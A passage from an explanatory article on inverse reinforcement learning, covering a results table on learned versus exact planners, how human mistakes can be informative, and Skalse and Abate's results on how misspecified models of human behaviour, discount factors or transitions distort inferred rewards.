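| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network started at optimal, then adjusted | 87% | 86% |
| Network adjusted without that start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, person assumed near-optimal | 96% | 48% |

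The fifth row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, since an algorithm that did not assume people plan well learned almost nothing useful. Learning with known rewards gave the best average. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the neural planner's errors outweigh the benefit of learning people's mistakes. This is true for the noiseless planners, where the exact method did better despite its wrong model, but the learned planner did much better on average for the noisy ones.

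These were simulations, and the first algorithm used 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. With real people, someone would have to supply those rewards, and people may make different mistakes in different tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns from data, but trains a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour. This avoids a separate planner, though its training examples still need known rewards.

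Mistakes can even be informative once the observer understands them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a hole lies near two possible rewards. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which one the person prefers.

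### How much a wrong model distorts the reward

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, and Skalse and Abate cite a study that found detectable differences between human data and data from the standard models. They therefore ask which modelling errors still leave the inferred reward usable.

If the observer only needs the correct optimal policies, the exponential model with Q* tolerates many errors, as long as the expert takes every action with positive probability and takes the best actions most often. The observer correctly infers that room 2 is better whether the noisy expert takes action a 90% of the time or 60%. If the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, this model tolerates only a wrong α, and the maximum-entropy model tolerates only a wrong entropy weight. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error, even when only the optimal policies matter.

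Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace this yes-or-no test with the STARC distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. They prove that for any continuous model of the expert, a tiny change in the policy can cause an error close to 1 if the set of possible rewards is broad enough.

When rewards barely affect behaviour, experts with opposite preferences can have almost identical policies. With α = 1, an expert with the reward (0, 0.01) takes a 50.1% of the time, and one with (0.01, 0) takes it 49.9% of the time. For the noisy expert, by contrast, a change from 90% to 89% lowers the inferred reward difference only from 4.394 to 4.181.

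The theorem is therefore about the worst case, and here an observer who gets the preference backwards loses at most 0.01. But this estimate assumes that α is 1. If α is 0.01, the same behaviour comes from a difference of 1, and the loss is a hundred times as large.

Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can produce a large error in the reward. Suppose the observer of the perfect expert assumes γ = 0.5 when it is really 0.51. Shaping the reward (0, 1) with a potential of 100 for room 2 gives a reward of 50 for entering the room and −49 for each step of staying there. This reward fits the expert perfectly under γ = 0.5. With γ = 0.51, going to room 2 and staying is worth 50 − 51 = −1, so a planner using this reward would stay in room 1.

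The example needs a very large potential, so a prior that favours small rewards would make it improbable. It can't occur with a state-only reward, where the noisy expert's inferred difference would be 4.394 instead of 4.308 and room 2 would still be better. In larger MDPs, a wrong discount factor can still distort state-only rewards, because it changes how the observer compares a nearby reward with a distant one.

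Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is in the restricted set. In the 2022 paper, they extend this argument to priors. If the true reward lies in some set with 95% probability, the method always returns a reward from that set when one fits, and the model's errors are harmless within the set, then the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one with at least 95% probability. The 95% is a judgement about what people want, and the observer has to justify it with something other than the demonstrations.
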